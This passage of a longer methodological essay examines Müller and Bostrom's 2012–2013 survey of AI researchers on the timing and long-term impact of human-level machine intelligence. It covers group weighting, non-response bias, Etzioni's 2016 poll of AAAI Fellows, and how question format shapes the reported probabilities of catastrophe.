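Everyone on the list except the members of a Greek association received an email with a personal link to a one-page web form. The form accepted answers only through these links, which largely kept out uninvited people. Anyone who had not answered after ten days got a reminder, and a final one ten days later. Müller and Bostrom could tell from the links who had answered, but they promised to publish the answers anonymously.

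In their letter to highly cited AI researchers, they asked for a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". They also said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its full title, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so even someone who had never heard of Bostrom could guess that he thought the technology dangerous. This might have attracted people who shared his worry or put off people who did not, but there is no evidence either way.

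The form opened with the definition of HLMI. One person wrote back that they could not say what the "typical human" in it is, and Müller and Bostrom had to talk them into answering. Four questions about AI followed:

1. Which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI? Respondents could tick any of 17 options.
2. By what year would there be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI exists, if science continues without major disruption?
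3. Once HLMI exists, how likely is it that machine intelligence will greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within 30 years?
4. How positive or negative would the overall impact of HLMI on humanity be in the long run?

Müller and Bostrom asked about research approaches first, partly so that people would think about what HLMI involves before they guessed a date. The form ended with three questions about the respondent's expertise and discipline, and with a space for comments.

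Respondents had to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" when answering the questions about superintelligence and about the impact on humanity. The 2011 outcome question had no such instruction. The assumption makes the answers easier to compare, but it also makes them conditional. If someone thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 20% chance of turning out extremely badly if it does, her overall probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI is 10%.

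Some respondents considered HLMI impossible but had to imagine it. About 30 ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in the list of research approaches, but only two chose "never" as the date for a 10% chance of HLMI, so most of the 30 must have skipped the date question or not meant their tick literally. Tom Ziemke objected in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* that the form forced "non-believers" to assume HLMI, which would make their answers very hard to interpret.

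For the outcome question, respondents chose a percentage for each of the five outcomes in one-point steps. The form displayed the running total in green if it was 100% and in red otherwise, so a respondent who raised one outcome had to lower others to keep the total at 100%. The form now labelled the worst outcome "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The brackets make "existential catastrophe" look more like an explanation of "extremely bad" than the slash on the 2011 form did.

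Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, raised what he called the "compared to what" problem. Respondents might compare a future with HLMI to the present, or to a future without HLMI in which humanity could suffer a disaster that HLMI would have prevented. Sutton also denied that there is a single "impact on humanity", since people differ about what is good and bad.

### Who received it

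| Group | Members | Date of the survey | Invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| AGI | Participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012 | about ten days after the conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | about 250 | 26 | 10% |
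| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | May 2013 | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| All | | | 549 | 170 | 31% |

Müller organised the PT-AI conference in Thessaloniki more than a year before he and Bostrom sent out the form. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* describes the conference, based on its list of speakers, as a fairly even mixture of philosophers, computer scientists and others, such as cognitive scientists. According to Müller and Bostrom, most participants did no technical work and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, gave a keynote and later refused to fill in the form. The 88 participants included about 15 people from a workshop on the web and philosophy, a number of whom did not respond. If none of them did, the response rate among the rest was 59%.

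The AGI group came from AGI-12, which Müller and Bostrom hosted, and from AGI Impacts, a meeting on the effects and risks of AGI that they organised alongside it. Seven of the 111 participants attended only AGI Impacts. Müller and Bostrom announced the survey at the meeting, which probably helped this group reach the highest response rate of the four.

EETN is a professional association that admits only published AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom could not get the members' individual addresses, so they sent the invitation and reminders to the EETN mailing list. They therefore could not tell which members had answered.

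Müller and Bostrom built the TOP100 group from the list of top authors in artificial intelligence on Microsoft Academic Search, a search engine for scholarly work, ranked by citations over all years. They replaced authors who had died to bring the list back to 100, then searched the web for professional email addresses. Researchers with long careers had an advantage over newer ones because the ranking counted citations from all years. Müller and Bostrom describe the group as senior, older than the average academic, and strongly American.

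Several people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom wrote to them only once but counted their response in each group, so the 170 responses probably came from somewhat fewer than 170 people. A respondent who had attended both the Thessaloniki and Oxford conferences would affect both groups' means and count twice in the overall mean. The paper does not give the number of people who belonged to more than one group.

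Of the 170 responses, 107 came from computer scientists, 20 from philosophers, and 14 from psychologists and cognitive scientists. The sample was much more specialised than the 2011 Oxford one, in which fewer than half of the respondents came from computing or engineering.

### The outcome figures

The table gives the mean probability, in percent, for each outcome. Because of rounding, the first two rows add up to 99 and 101.

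| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| EETN | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| TOP100 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

Every group rated the two good outcomes together as more likely than the two bad ones. PT-AI was the least hopeful, giving 41% to the good outcomes and 35% to the bad ones. EETN and TOP100 both gave about 60% to the good outcomes and about 20% to the bad ones.

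The AGI group had a higher mean for "extremely good" than PT-AI and TOP100. Its means for the two extremes added up to 52%, compared with 28% in TOP100. This is similar to the 2011 Oxford poll, where many respondents gave strong weight to both extremes. But the published means don't show whether individual AGI respondents also did this or whether the group was split between optimists and pessimists.

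Müller and Bostrom call PT-AI and AGI the theoretical groups and EETN and TOP100 the technical ones, and they describe the difference between them as notable. The two sides differ almost entirely about catastrophe. The theoretical groups gave "extremely bad" about 22% and the technical groups about 7%, while they gave "on balance bad" about 14% and 13%. The technical groups put most of the 15-point difference on "on balance good" instead.

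A few high answers could have produced the technical figures. The 29 TOP100 probabilities for "extremely bad" must add up to about 232 percentage points. Three answers of 75% would account for 225 of those points, so the other 26 could all have been close to 0%.

People may also have put very different futures under the same heading. Bill Hibbard commented that the main problem was a small group of humans using AI to dominate the rest, not human extinction. That could be an existential catastrophe if the domination were permanent, or "on balance bad" if it were not. David Davenport thought it likely that superior machines would replace humanity, and called this "probably a good thing", comparable to the step from Neanderthals to modern humans. Someone with his view could expect human extinction and still put most probability under "extremely good".

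### How the mix of groups affects the 18%

The overall mean depends on how many responses came from each group. Multiplying each group's mean for "extremely bad" by its number of responses, and dividing by the total number, gives

(43 × 18 + 72 × 24 + 26 × 6 + 29 × 8) / 170 = 2,890 / 170 = 17.0

The printed figure is 18%. Rounding in the group means could change the result by at most half a point, so it does not easily explain the difference. A better explanation is that some people left the outcome question blank. If about nine of the 55 technical respondents skipped it, the overall mean would round to 18%.

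Blank answers may also have affected the overall means on the survey's results page on the PT-AI conference website. For the same question, the page gives means of 26, 30, 20, 15 and 19%, from the best outcome to the worst, which differ from those in the paper. They add up to 110%, which cannot be right if everyone's answers added up to 100%. Some respondents may have left an outcome blank when they meant zero, and whoever calculated these means may have ignored the blanks. Scaling the means to total 100% gives 24, 27, 18, 14 and 17%, close to those in the paper. The discrepancies are small and don't change the general picture.

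The choice of weights matters much more:

| Method | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|
| Every response counts equally | 17% |
| Each of the four groups counts equally | 14% |
| Each group counts in proportion to the number invited | 12% |
| Every response counts equally, without the AGI group | 12% |
| Theoretical groups only | 22% |
| Technical groups only | 7% |

AGI participants made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of respondents, while EETN members made up 46% of those invited and 15% of respondents. Because the AGI group also had the highest mean, it accounted for about 10 of the 17 percentage points in the overall figure, and the two technical groups together accounted for little more than two. If every group had responded at the same rate and each group's mean had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been 12%.

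The right weighting depends on whose opinion one wants to know. Müller and Bostrom did not draw their four groups from a single larger population, so the 18% is not an estimate of what AI researchers in general thought. AGI researchers were a small minority of the field in 2013, so an estimate for the whole field should give AGI conference participants far less than 42% of the weight, and the result would presumably be closer to the technical groups' 7%. That 7% is itself unreliable, because it comes from 55 responses by highly cited authors and members of one national association.

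A researcher could also have obtained a much higher or lower headline figure with the same questionnaire by surveying only one group. Surveying only attendees of the Oxford conferences would have given 24%, and only the most-cited authors, 8%. Either figure could truthfully be attributed to "experts in AI".

### Why the groups might differ

If the groups were random samples, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap between 22% and 7%. Even if every answer were either 0% or 100%, which is the widest spread possible with these means, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, and the gap is almost three times that. Chance could easily explain the gap between EETN and TOP100, and perhaps the one between PT-AI and AGI.

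Müller and Bostrom do not explain the gap between the theoretical and technical groups, so what follows is inference. The gap does not clearly show that people who build AI worry less than people who only think about it, because AGI participants were counted as theoretical even though Müller and Bostrom say the vast majority of them do technical work. Neither enthusiasm for AGI nor scepticism about it can explain the high figures in both theoretical groups, since many PT-AI participants doubted that progress would be easy while AGI participants wanted to pursue general AI right away.

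The theoretical groups shared an interest in large questions about AI. Someone who attends a conference on the philosophy of AI, or on AGI, has probably thought more about the technology's long-term consequences than someone who works on scheduling algorithms. If this leads to better judgment, the theoretical groups' higher figures deserve more weight. But people may also choose to think about a danger because they already believe in it.

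The survey can't settle this because it did not measure how much respondents knew about long-term risk. On a scale from 0 to 9, respondents rated their expertise on the questions at a mean of 5.85 and their expertise in technical AI work at a mean of 6.26. The paper does not break these ratings down by group, and people who rate themselves highly may still judge poorly when asked about a machine that nobody has built.

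There is some evidence that AGI participants and the most-cited authors imagined different routes to HLMI. In the list of research approaches, 46% of the AGI group and nobody in TOP100 ticked whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain's structure into a computer in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. Müller and Bostrom found no other significant differences between groups in this list. People who disagree about how a machine would work might well disagree about how dangerous it would be, but the paper does not report whether those who ticked brain emulation also gave higher probabilities of catastrophe.

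Another possible explanation is that the Oxford meetings attracted worried people, especially because one was about risk. The seven people who came only for that meeting cannot be the main reason for the AGI group's 24%. Even if all seven had responded and given 100% to "extremely bad", the other 65 respondents would still have averaged about 16%, twice the TOP100 figure. People who attended both meetings could have had a larger effect, but the paper does not report how many there were.

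The theoretical groups also knew Müller and Bostrom from conferences the two had organised, whereas most people in the technical groups had probably never heard of them. Müller and Bostrom mention this to explain the response rates, but it might also have influenced the answers. Participants who had just heard Bostrom's arguments in Oxford could have found them convincing, and some might have wanted to be agreeable. Both effects would be less likely for PT-AI, whose members answered a year after their conference.

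Finally, the groups disagreed about how soon HLMI would lead to superintelligence. The table gives the median probability for each group.

| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% |

Someone who expects machines to stay near human level for generations has less reason to fear that humanity will lose control of them. As a rough illustration of how much this matters, suppose that an extremely bad outcome is possible only if superintelligence arrives within 30 years. The TOP100 group gave that arrival a 50% chance and an extremely bad outcome an 8% chance, which implies a 16% chance of an extremely bad outcome once superintelligence exists. If the group had shared the AGI group's 90% estimate for the arrival, its probability of an extremely bad outcome would have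 been about 14%. On these assumptions, the difference in expected speed explains 6 of the 16 percentage points between the two groups' probabilities of an extremely bad outcome. The calculation is only illustrative because it mixes medians with means.

Speed explains much less of the difference between PT-AI and EETN. Their medians for superintelligence within 30 years were 60% and 55%, but their means for an extremely bad outcome were 18% and 6%. It seems likely that there were several causes and that they differed between groups.

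In their comments, prominent researchers disagreed widely about the risks. Wolfram Burgard, a roboticist, had no fears about HLMI and wanted to see more such systems in transport, manufacturing and the home. Stephen Muggleton attributed the fear of AI largely to the sale of books and films. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, thought the generality of intelligence would make AI harder to control than engineered biological systems, and told the field to grow up. Ted Goertzel, who had helped run the AGI-09 survey, thought people often exaggerated the risks.

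### HLMI or superintelligence?

Müller and Bostrom present the outcome figures under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", but the question was about HLMI, which only has to match a typical human in most professions. Their abstract also links the answers to superintelligence, because it describes the move from HLMI to superintelligence and then gives the chance that "this development" turns out badly. Bostrom's book more accurately titles the chart of the answers "Overall long-term impact of HLMI".

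The heading is partly justified. The question was about the long run, and the preceding one was about superintelligence. A respondent who gave superintelligence a 90% chance of following within 30 years would naturally take it into account. But half of the TOP100 respondents who answered the earlier question put that chance at 50% or less, and some of them may have been thinking mainly about machines that do ordinary jobs. Several comments concerned unemployment and the distribution of wealth. One anonymous respondent imagined a few very rich owners of the technology and a majority who must make do with very little.

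The 18% is therefore the mean probability of catastrophe given HLMI and whatever each respondent expected to come after it. The probability given superintelligence, which respondents were not asked for directly, could be considerably higher. Across all respondents, the mean probability of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI was 62%. If only superintelligence arriving within that time could cause an extremely bad outcome, the 18% would correspond to about 29% given superintelligence.

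### What Müller and Bostrom concluded

Müller and Bostrom say their aim was to "gauge the perception, not to get well-founded predictions", and that readers should treat the results with some caution. They put the raw data online and hoped that someone would repeat the questionnaire later to see how opinions had changed.

Müller and Bostrom summarize the outcome question less cautiously. Adding the 13% for "on balance bad" to the 18% for "extremely bad", they write that the experts put the probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. They round this to "about one in three" in the abstract and in their shorter 2014 version, though "three in ten" would have been closer. The figure was 35% for PT-AI and 36% for AGI, but 19% for EETN and 21% for TOP100, the group with the best claim to be called leading AI researchers.

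They conclude from these results that superintelligence will probably come within a few decades and could well be bad for humanity, which they consider reason enough to study its effects "before it is too late". They then argue more modestly that they know of no compelling reason to think that AI progress will stop or that superintelligent systems will be good for humanity. This second argument does not depend on the survey.

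In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) draws a weaker conclusion from the same data. He warns about small samples, selection biases and, above all, the unreliability of subjective opinions. In his view, the surveys suggest only that the subject deserves a closer look and that a wide range of outcomes has a significant chance of occurring, including some as bad as human extinction. His own view is more polarised than the respondents', because he considers an extremely good or extremely bad outcome somewhat more likely than a balanced one. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) praised this treatment of expert opinion as clear and level-headed, though he was not fully independent, having commented on drafts of the survey paper.

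The book's chart shows only TOP100 and the combined sample, so it omits the AGI group's 24%. Its figures also differ from those in the paper's table, which summarises the same answers using means. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of notes for an online discussion of the book, the chart's bars are "renormalized" medians, which presumably means that Bostrom took the median for each outcome and rescaled the five medians to add up to 100%. If most people give the worst outcome a low probability and a few give it a high one, this makes its bar shorter than the mean would.

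## Who did not answer, and how much that could change the figures

The means in the 2012–2013 table describe only the people who replied, and 379 of the 549 invited did not. Müller and Bostrom wrote to the 100 most-cited authors that the questionnaire would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", but only 29 of them replied.

Nobody knows what the people who did not respond would have answered. But the most their answers could have changed the figures can be calculated with simple arithmetic, and there is a little evidence about the direction of the change.

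### Getting on the list and sending a reply

The 18% is based only on people who were on one of the four lists and replied. The response rate measures only the share of people on the lists who replied.

The AGI group had the highest response rate, at 65%, but it consisted only of people who had attended an AGI conference in Oxford. Replies from all 111 would have given their exact average opinion, but little information about researchers who never considered attending.

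EETN's membership list was fairly neutral, since researchers join a national association largely because of where they work, which presumably has little to do with their views on catastrophe. But only about 10% of members replied, so EETN's low figure of 6% comes from 26 people. The TOP100 list was also fairly neutral because it ranked people by citations and not by their interest in the future of AI, although it favoured older researchers.

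Knowing the organisers seems to have made people much more likely to reply. In the two groups that had attended Müller and Bostrom's conferences, 115 of 199 people replied (58%), compared with 55 of about 350 (16%) in the other two. Müller and Bostrom attribute the difference to familiarity, but the way people were contacted may also have mattered. EETN members were invited through a mailing list, and such messages are easier to ignore than personal ones. The TOP100 addresses came from web searches, and some may have been out of date. Some of the 71 TOP100 authors who did not reply may therefore never have seen the invitation, in which case their opinions did not affect whether they replied.

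The four groups rank in the same order by response rate and by the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome: AGI, PT-AI, TOP100, EETN. Perhaps interest in the subject makes people both more willing to answer and more worried. If so, the respondents in each group were probably more worried than those who did not answer.

The few people who replied in EETN and TOP100 gave the lowest figures of the four groups. If worry were the main reason for replying, we would expect them to be unusually worried. Four groups are too few to tell whether the members who didn't reply were even less worried, or whether worry had little to do with who replied.

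### Limits on the true average

Let r be the response rate, written as a fraction. Then

full-group mean = r × respondents' mean + (1 − r) × non-respondents' mean

In the TOP100 group, 29 of 100 people answered (r = 0.29), and their mean for "extremely bad" was 8%. They contribute 0.29 × 8, or about 2.3 percentage points, to the full-group mean. The rest depends on the 71 who did not answer, and the table shows the full-group mean under several assumptions about them.

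| What the 71 silent authors would have answered | Mean for all 100 |
|---|---|
| All 0% | 2% |
| Half 0%, half the respondents' 8% | 5% |
| One in ten 0%, the rest 8% | 7% |
| All 8%, like the respondents | 8% |
| All 24%, like the AGI group | 19% |
| All 100% | 73% |

The last row is only a logical maximum. It would require 71 of the most-cited authors in AI to be certain of catastrophe, and nobody believes they are. The 2% in the first row is easier to imagine, because a researcher who thinks the whole idea is science fiction might well answer 0%. But all 71 would have to think so, including those who didn't reply only because they were busy.

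The 29 people who answered chose to do so, so an ordinary margin of error would give a false sense of precision. If they were a random sample of the 100, and their answers had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 13%.

The same formula gives a minimum and maximum for each group:

| Group | Response rate | Respondents' mean | If all the silent said 0% | If all the silent said 100% |
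|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 49% | 18% | 9% | 60% |
| AGI | 65% | 24% | 16% | 51% |
| EETN | 10% | 6% | 1% | 90% |
| TOP100 | 29% | 8% | 2% | 73% |
| All | 31% | 18% | 6% | 75% |

The gap between the minimum and the maximum equals the share of people who did not reply, whatever the respondents said. The EETN figure is very weak because its 26 responses leave a range of about 90 points.

The AGI group's minimum is more informative. If every participant who did not reply had answered 0%, the group's mean would still have been about 16%, twice the TOP100 respondents' mean. Non-response therefore can't explain the high level of concern at the Oxford conferences. It could explain the gap between the two groups, but only if the TOP100 authors who did not reply were much more worried than those who did. Their mean answer would have had to be at least 19%, even if every missing AGI answer were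 0%.

These ranges are slightly too narrow, because some people who returned the form probably left the outcome question blank. If five of the 29 TOP100 respondents left it blank, the response rate for that question would be 24%, and the range would be 2% to 78%.

The formula also works for percentages. At AGI-11, about 51 of the 60 respondents agreed that AGI would be a net positive event. If the surveyors emailed 200 people, the share of those 200 who agreed could have been anywhere from about 26% to 96%. The 2011 Oxford poll has no published mean to start from, and the AGI-09 survey has no published response rate.

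### A refusal and a follow-up

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea would be less inclined to answer. They quote a reply they considered typical, from Hubert Dreyfus, the PT-AI keynote speaker who refused to take part: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Dreyfus thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and ignored the failure of all work in AI. He also thought that even writing such a questionnaire was a waste of time.

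Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 for HLMI, or tick "never", so they could answer without assuming that superintelligence was imminent. Some strong sceptics, or at least people willing to sound like them, did take part, since about 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Dreyfus had a better case against the later questions, which he could answer only by supposing that HLMI would exist.

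To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100. They sent each one a personal email urging them to respond and explaining that this would help the researchers understand bias. They left out the AGI group because it already seemed biased in the opposite direction, and EETN because they could not tell which of its members had replied.

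Three of the 28 answered, one from PT-AI and two from TOP100. Müller and Bostrom compared their dates for HLMI with those of the earlier respondents in the same group. The two TOP100 respondents expected HLMI earlier than the others. Their dates for a 50% chance were 25 years before the group's median of 2050, so they must have averaged about 2025. The PT-AI participant's date was 9 years earlier than the group's mean but 55 years later than its median.

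Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents would expect HLMI later, but they add that the sample is too small to judge confidently. The PT-AI result fits their conclusion less well, because the extra respondent expected HLMI later than the group's median. The group's mean was far above that median because of a few extremely late dates. (Comparing the respondent with the mean and with the median gives two different dates for the same person, 2083 and 2103, so there is probably a misprint.) But half of any group is later than its median, so one such respondent is very little evidence that non-respondents expect HLMI later.

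The check also had a response rate of only 11%, lower than that of the survey it was meant to test. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), a chapter in a review of American social surveys, calls high response rates critical in follow-ups of this kind. The 25 people who ignored a personal request presumably included those most hostile to the questionnaire, such as anyone who shared Dreyfus's opinion, so the follow-up could hardly have detected the bias that most worried Müller and Bostrom.

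The follow-up's main limitation is that it compared only dates. The three people may also have answered the outcome question, but the paper does not report their answers. The follow-up therefore provides no direct evidence on whether people who did not respond to the survey were more or less worried about catastrophe.

### Which way missing sceptics would move the figures

Answers from the missing sceptics would probably have lowered the 18%, but this depends on what they were sceptical about.

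Some researchers doubt that HLMI will arrive soon, or that it will change much when it does. In the 2011 Oxford poll, people who gave later dates tended to put more probability on a neutral outcome, though two or three respondents may have produced that correlation. Adding such people would reduce the probability of an extremely good outcome as well as that of an extremely bad one. Suppose that 20 of the 71 silent TOP100 authors would have put 100% on "more or less neutral", and that the other 51 would have answered like the respondents. The means would then change as follows:

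| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 respondents | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All 100, with 20 neutral sceptics | 16% | 32% | 35% | 10% | 6% |

Including sceptics of this kind would make extreme outcomes look less likely, but the good outcomes together would still be almost three times as likely as the bad ones.

Other researchers expect AI to become very capable but think fearing it is foolish. Their answers would shift probability from the bad outcomes to the good ones, so leaving them out would make the published figures too pessimistic. A few worried people may also have chosen not to answer, for example because they did not want a book to associate their field with catastrophe. There is no evidence of how many people in either group did not answer.

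Dreyfus is a harder case because he rejected the question itself. The formula requires a number for everyone who did not reply, and he may not have had one, since someone who thinks HLMI is a confused idea need not have an opinion about its consequences. Counting him as 0% would treat his refusal as confidence that HLMI would be safe, which he did not claim. It would make more sense to report separately the share of people who reject the premise. His estimate of the overall risk from HLMI, as opposed to the risk once it exists, would presumably have been close to 0%.

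In an *FAQ* about its later surveys of AI researchers, AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that something like 10% of non-respondents might have refused because of their opinions, but it considers a share that high unlikely. If the same share of TOP100 non-respondents had refused for this reason and would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents would have answered like the respondents, the mean would fall only from 8% to about 7%. The share could well have been larger in 2013, because Müller and Bostrom's letter asked about the impacts of intelligent machines and gave the title of Bostrom's book, while the invitations to the later surveys did not mention risk. Even if half of the non-respondents had been such sceptics, the mean would have fallen to about 5%.

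Non-response by sceptics could have made the TOP100 figure somewhat too high, but that figure was already low and could not have fallen much. The figures for the theoretical groups could have fallen further. Half of the PT-AI participants did not reply, and many participants were critical of claims about AI. If everyone who did not reply had answered 0%, the PT-AI mean would drop from 18% to 9%.

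### Low response rates in other surveys

A survey's response rate is a poor guide to its non-response bias. In *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, Groves and Peytcheva (2008) analysed 959 estimates for which they could compare respondents with a known value, drawn from 59 studies designed to measure this bias. The response rate had very little correlation with the size of the bias.

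The reason is visible if one rearranges the formula:

bias = (1 − r) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

Nonresponse bias depends on both the response rate and how much nonrespondents' answers would have differed, on average, from respondents' answers. If the difference is 50 points, a survey with an 80% response rate will be off by 10 points. If there is no difference, even a survey with a 10% response rate has no nonresponse bias.

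Brick and Tourangeau re-examined the same data in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias* (2017). They pointed out that the 959 estimates were not independent, because many came from the same survey, and gave each of the 59 surveys a combined bias score. Their results depended somewhat on how they calculated this score, according to *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (2017), a survey methodologist's blog post. The weak correlation between individual estimates and response rates therefore does not settle whether surveys with more replies are better overall.

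The National Research Council describes cases where nonresponse changed a survey's results and cases where it did not. The Pew Research Center found little difference when it compared a five-day poll with a 25% response rate to a longer, more thorough one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven.

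Estimates of how many Americans volunteer were much less accurate. People who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys, so as response rates fell, volunteers made up a growing share of respondents. As a result, surveys did not show the decline that appeared in other measures of community life. Weighting by age, sex and similar characteristics could not fix this, because volunteers were more likely to respond within each subgroup.

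Müller and Bostrom's survey seems closer to the volunteering case than to Pew's. Many questions in a general poll are unrelated to why a person picks up the phone. Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire covered one subject, which the invitation named, so interest in that subject could easily have influenced both who replied and how they answered. Reweighting the groups, which can lower the overall figure from 17% to 12%, corrects for too many replies from AGI participants compared with EETN members, but it still assumes that the people in each group who did not reply agreed with those who did.

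Bias also varies between questions in the same survey. The people who answered might have had typical views on dates and unusual views on catastrophe, or the reverse, so even a large and successful follow-up on dates would have left the outcome figures in doubt.

This problem has no simple remedy. Researchers studying volunteering could look up what non-respondents had said in an earlier survey, but no such record exists of the 71 authors' views on HLMI. Pressing harder for replies can help, but the National Research Council cites work by Fricker and Tourangeau in which people who were harder to persuade gave lower-quality answers to some questions. A busy professor who replies only to stop the reminders may fill in all five percentages without much thought.

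US federal agencies must analyze non-response bias when they expect fewer than 80% of people to respond to a survey. Response rates in all four of Müller and Bostrom's groups were well below that. The rule did not apply to their survey, and they deserve credit for attempting a check, since the published accounts of AGI-09, the 2011 Oxford poll and AGI-11 contain no mention of one.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

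In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, publicly disputed the quality of this evidence. In *MIT Technology Review*, he complained about alarming news coverage of AI and blamed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for much of it. He objected that Bostrom's main source of data on when human-level intelligence would arrive was surveys of opinion, and he presented a survey of his own.

Etzioni's respondents were Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an honour for researchers who have usually made significant contributions for at least ten years. This was a good choice of list, because nobody became a Fellow by attending a meeting on the future of AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the association sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 Fellows in March 2016. It had one question, which quoted Bostrom's definition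 of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty people replied, a response rate of 41%:

| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted 92.5% of the respondents as not foreseeing superintelligence. According to the article's subtitle, few of those who should really know believe AI is a threat to humanity.

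The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objecting that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" and was surprised to be counted among those who saw no danger. They argue that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore catastrophic risks from climate change that are more than 25 years away. They add that the argument of *Superintelligence* does not depend on an early date, and that Bostrom thought the survey medians gave too little weight to late dates.

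Even taken at face value, the answers to Etzioni's question can't refute an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, and that the 20 people who answered "never" were certain of it. They would put the probability of catastrophe at 0%. The other 60 could have given any probability, so the average for all 80 could be anywhere from 0% to 75%. That range includes both Müller and Bostrom's 18% and the 8% from TOP100.

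The two surveys largely agree about timing. Half of the TOP100 respondents who gave a year did not expect a 50% chance of HLMI until 2050 or later, and the group's median estimate of the chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years was only 50%. Most people with such views would have had to tick "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe was a research associate, mentions a more detailed comparison by him and Russell that also found the results similar.

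Non-response could also have changed the result of Etzioni's poll. If all 113 Fellows who did not reply had answered "never", that answer's share would have been 69%, and if none had, it would have been 10%. Naming Bostrom in the question may also have influenced who replied, although the poll had only one question, so even Fellows with little interest in the subject might have answered.

Dafoe and Russell overstate their evidence in one place. They write that more than half of the TOP100 respondents gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. This shows that the group's average for bad outcomes did not come entirely from a few very worried people. But the figure combines "on balance bad" with existential catastrophe, so it does not show how many respondents were worried about the existential risk in the article's title. It would include someone who put 15% on "on balance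 bad" because of unemployment and 0% on catastrophe.

The "more than half" figure covers only the 29 people who answered, out of 100 authors on the list. More than half of 29 means at least 15 people. If it was exactly 15, the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 15% to 86%, depending on how the other 71 would have answered. Dafoe and Russell write that Bostrom "surveyed the top 100 most cited AI researchers", without mentioning that 71 of them did not answer.

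Both sides also assumed that the opinions of leading AI researchers are good evidence about the future. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) had tested this assumption on 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. They blame this partly on a lack of feedback, because forecasters improve when they learn whether they were right. Their study did not cover outcomes, but nobody had received feedback on the consequences of HLMI either. Even if every AAAI Fellow had replied and their opinions were fully known, those opinions could still have been wrong.

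Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016, in a note the magazine added to the end of the reply. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted his apology. He agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but disagreed with them on many details. He maintained that scientists should use data to assess claims about the risk of AI, and that his article had offered unique data on the topic. However, his survey had asked the Fellows when they thought superintelligence would be achieved and did not ask how dangerous they thought it would be.

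## How the question format and the reporting shaped the figures

Müller and Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, asked how HLMI would turn out. Respondents could answer only by dividing 100% among five boxes, and someone with no idea could put 20% in each. The overall means were 24, 28, 17, 13 and 18%, all within eight points of an even split. Some of that closeness may have come from the form rather than from what respondents believed.

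### Five boxes and the pull towards 20%

People tend to spread probability evenly over the possibilities a question suggests, so their answers depend on how the question divides those possibilities. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*. Fox and Rottenstreich demonstrated it in 2003 in a set of small experiments. Ding and Feldman (2025) describe and repeat these experiments in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*. Some participants judged the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week. Others judged the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The event is the same, but the first wording suggests two possibilities (it will or it won't) and the second suggests seven. Over three questions of this kind, 49% of answers to the second wording matched an equal share, such as one in seven, compared with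 19% of answers to the first.

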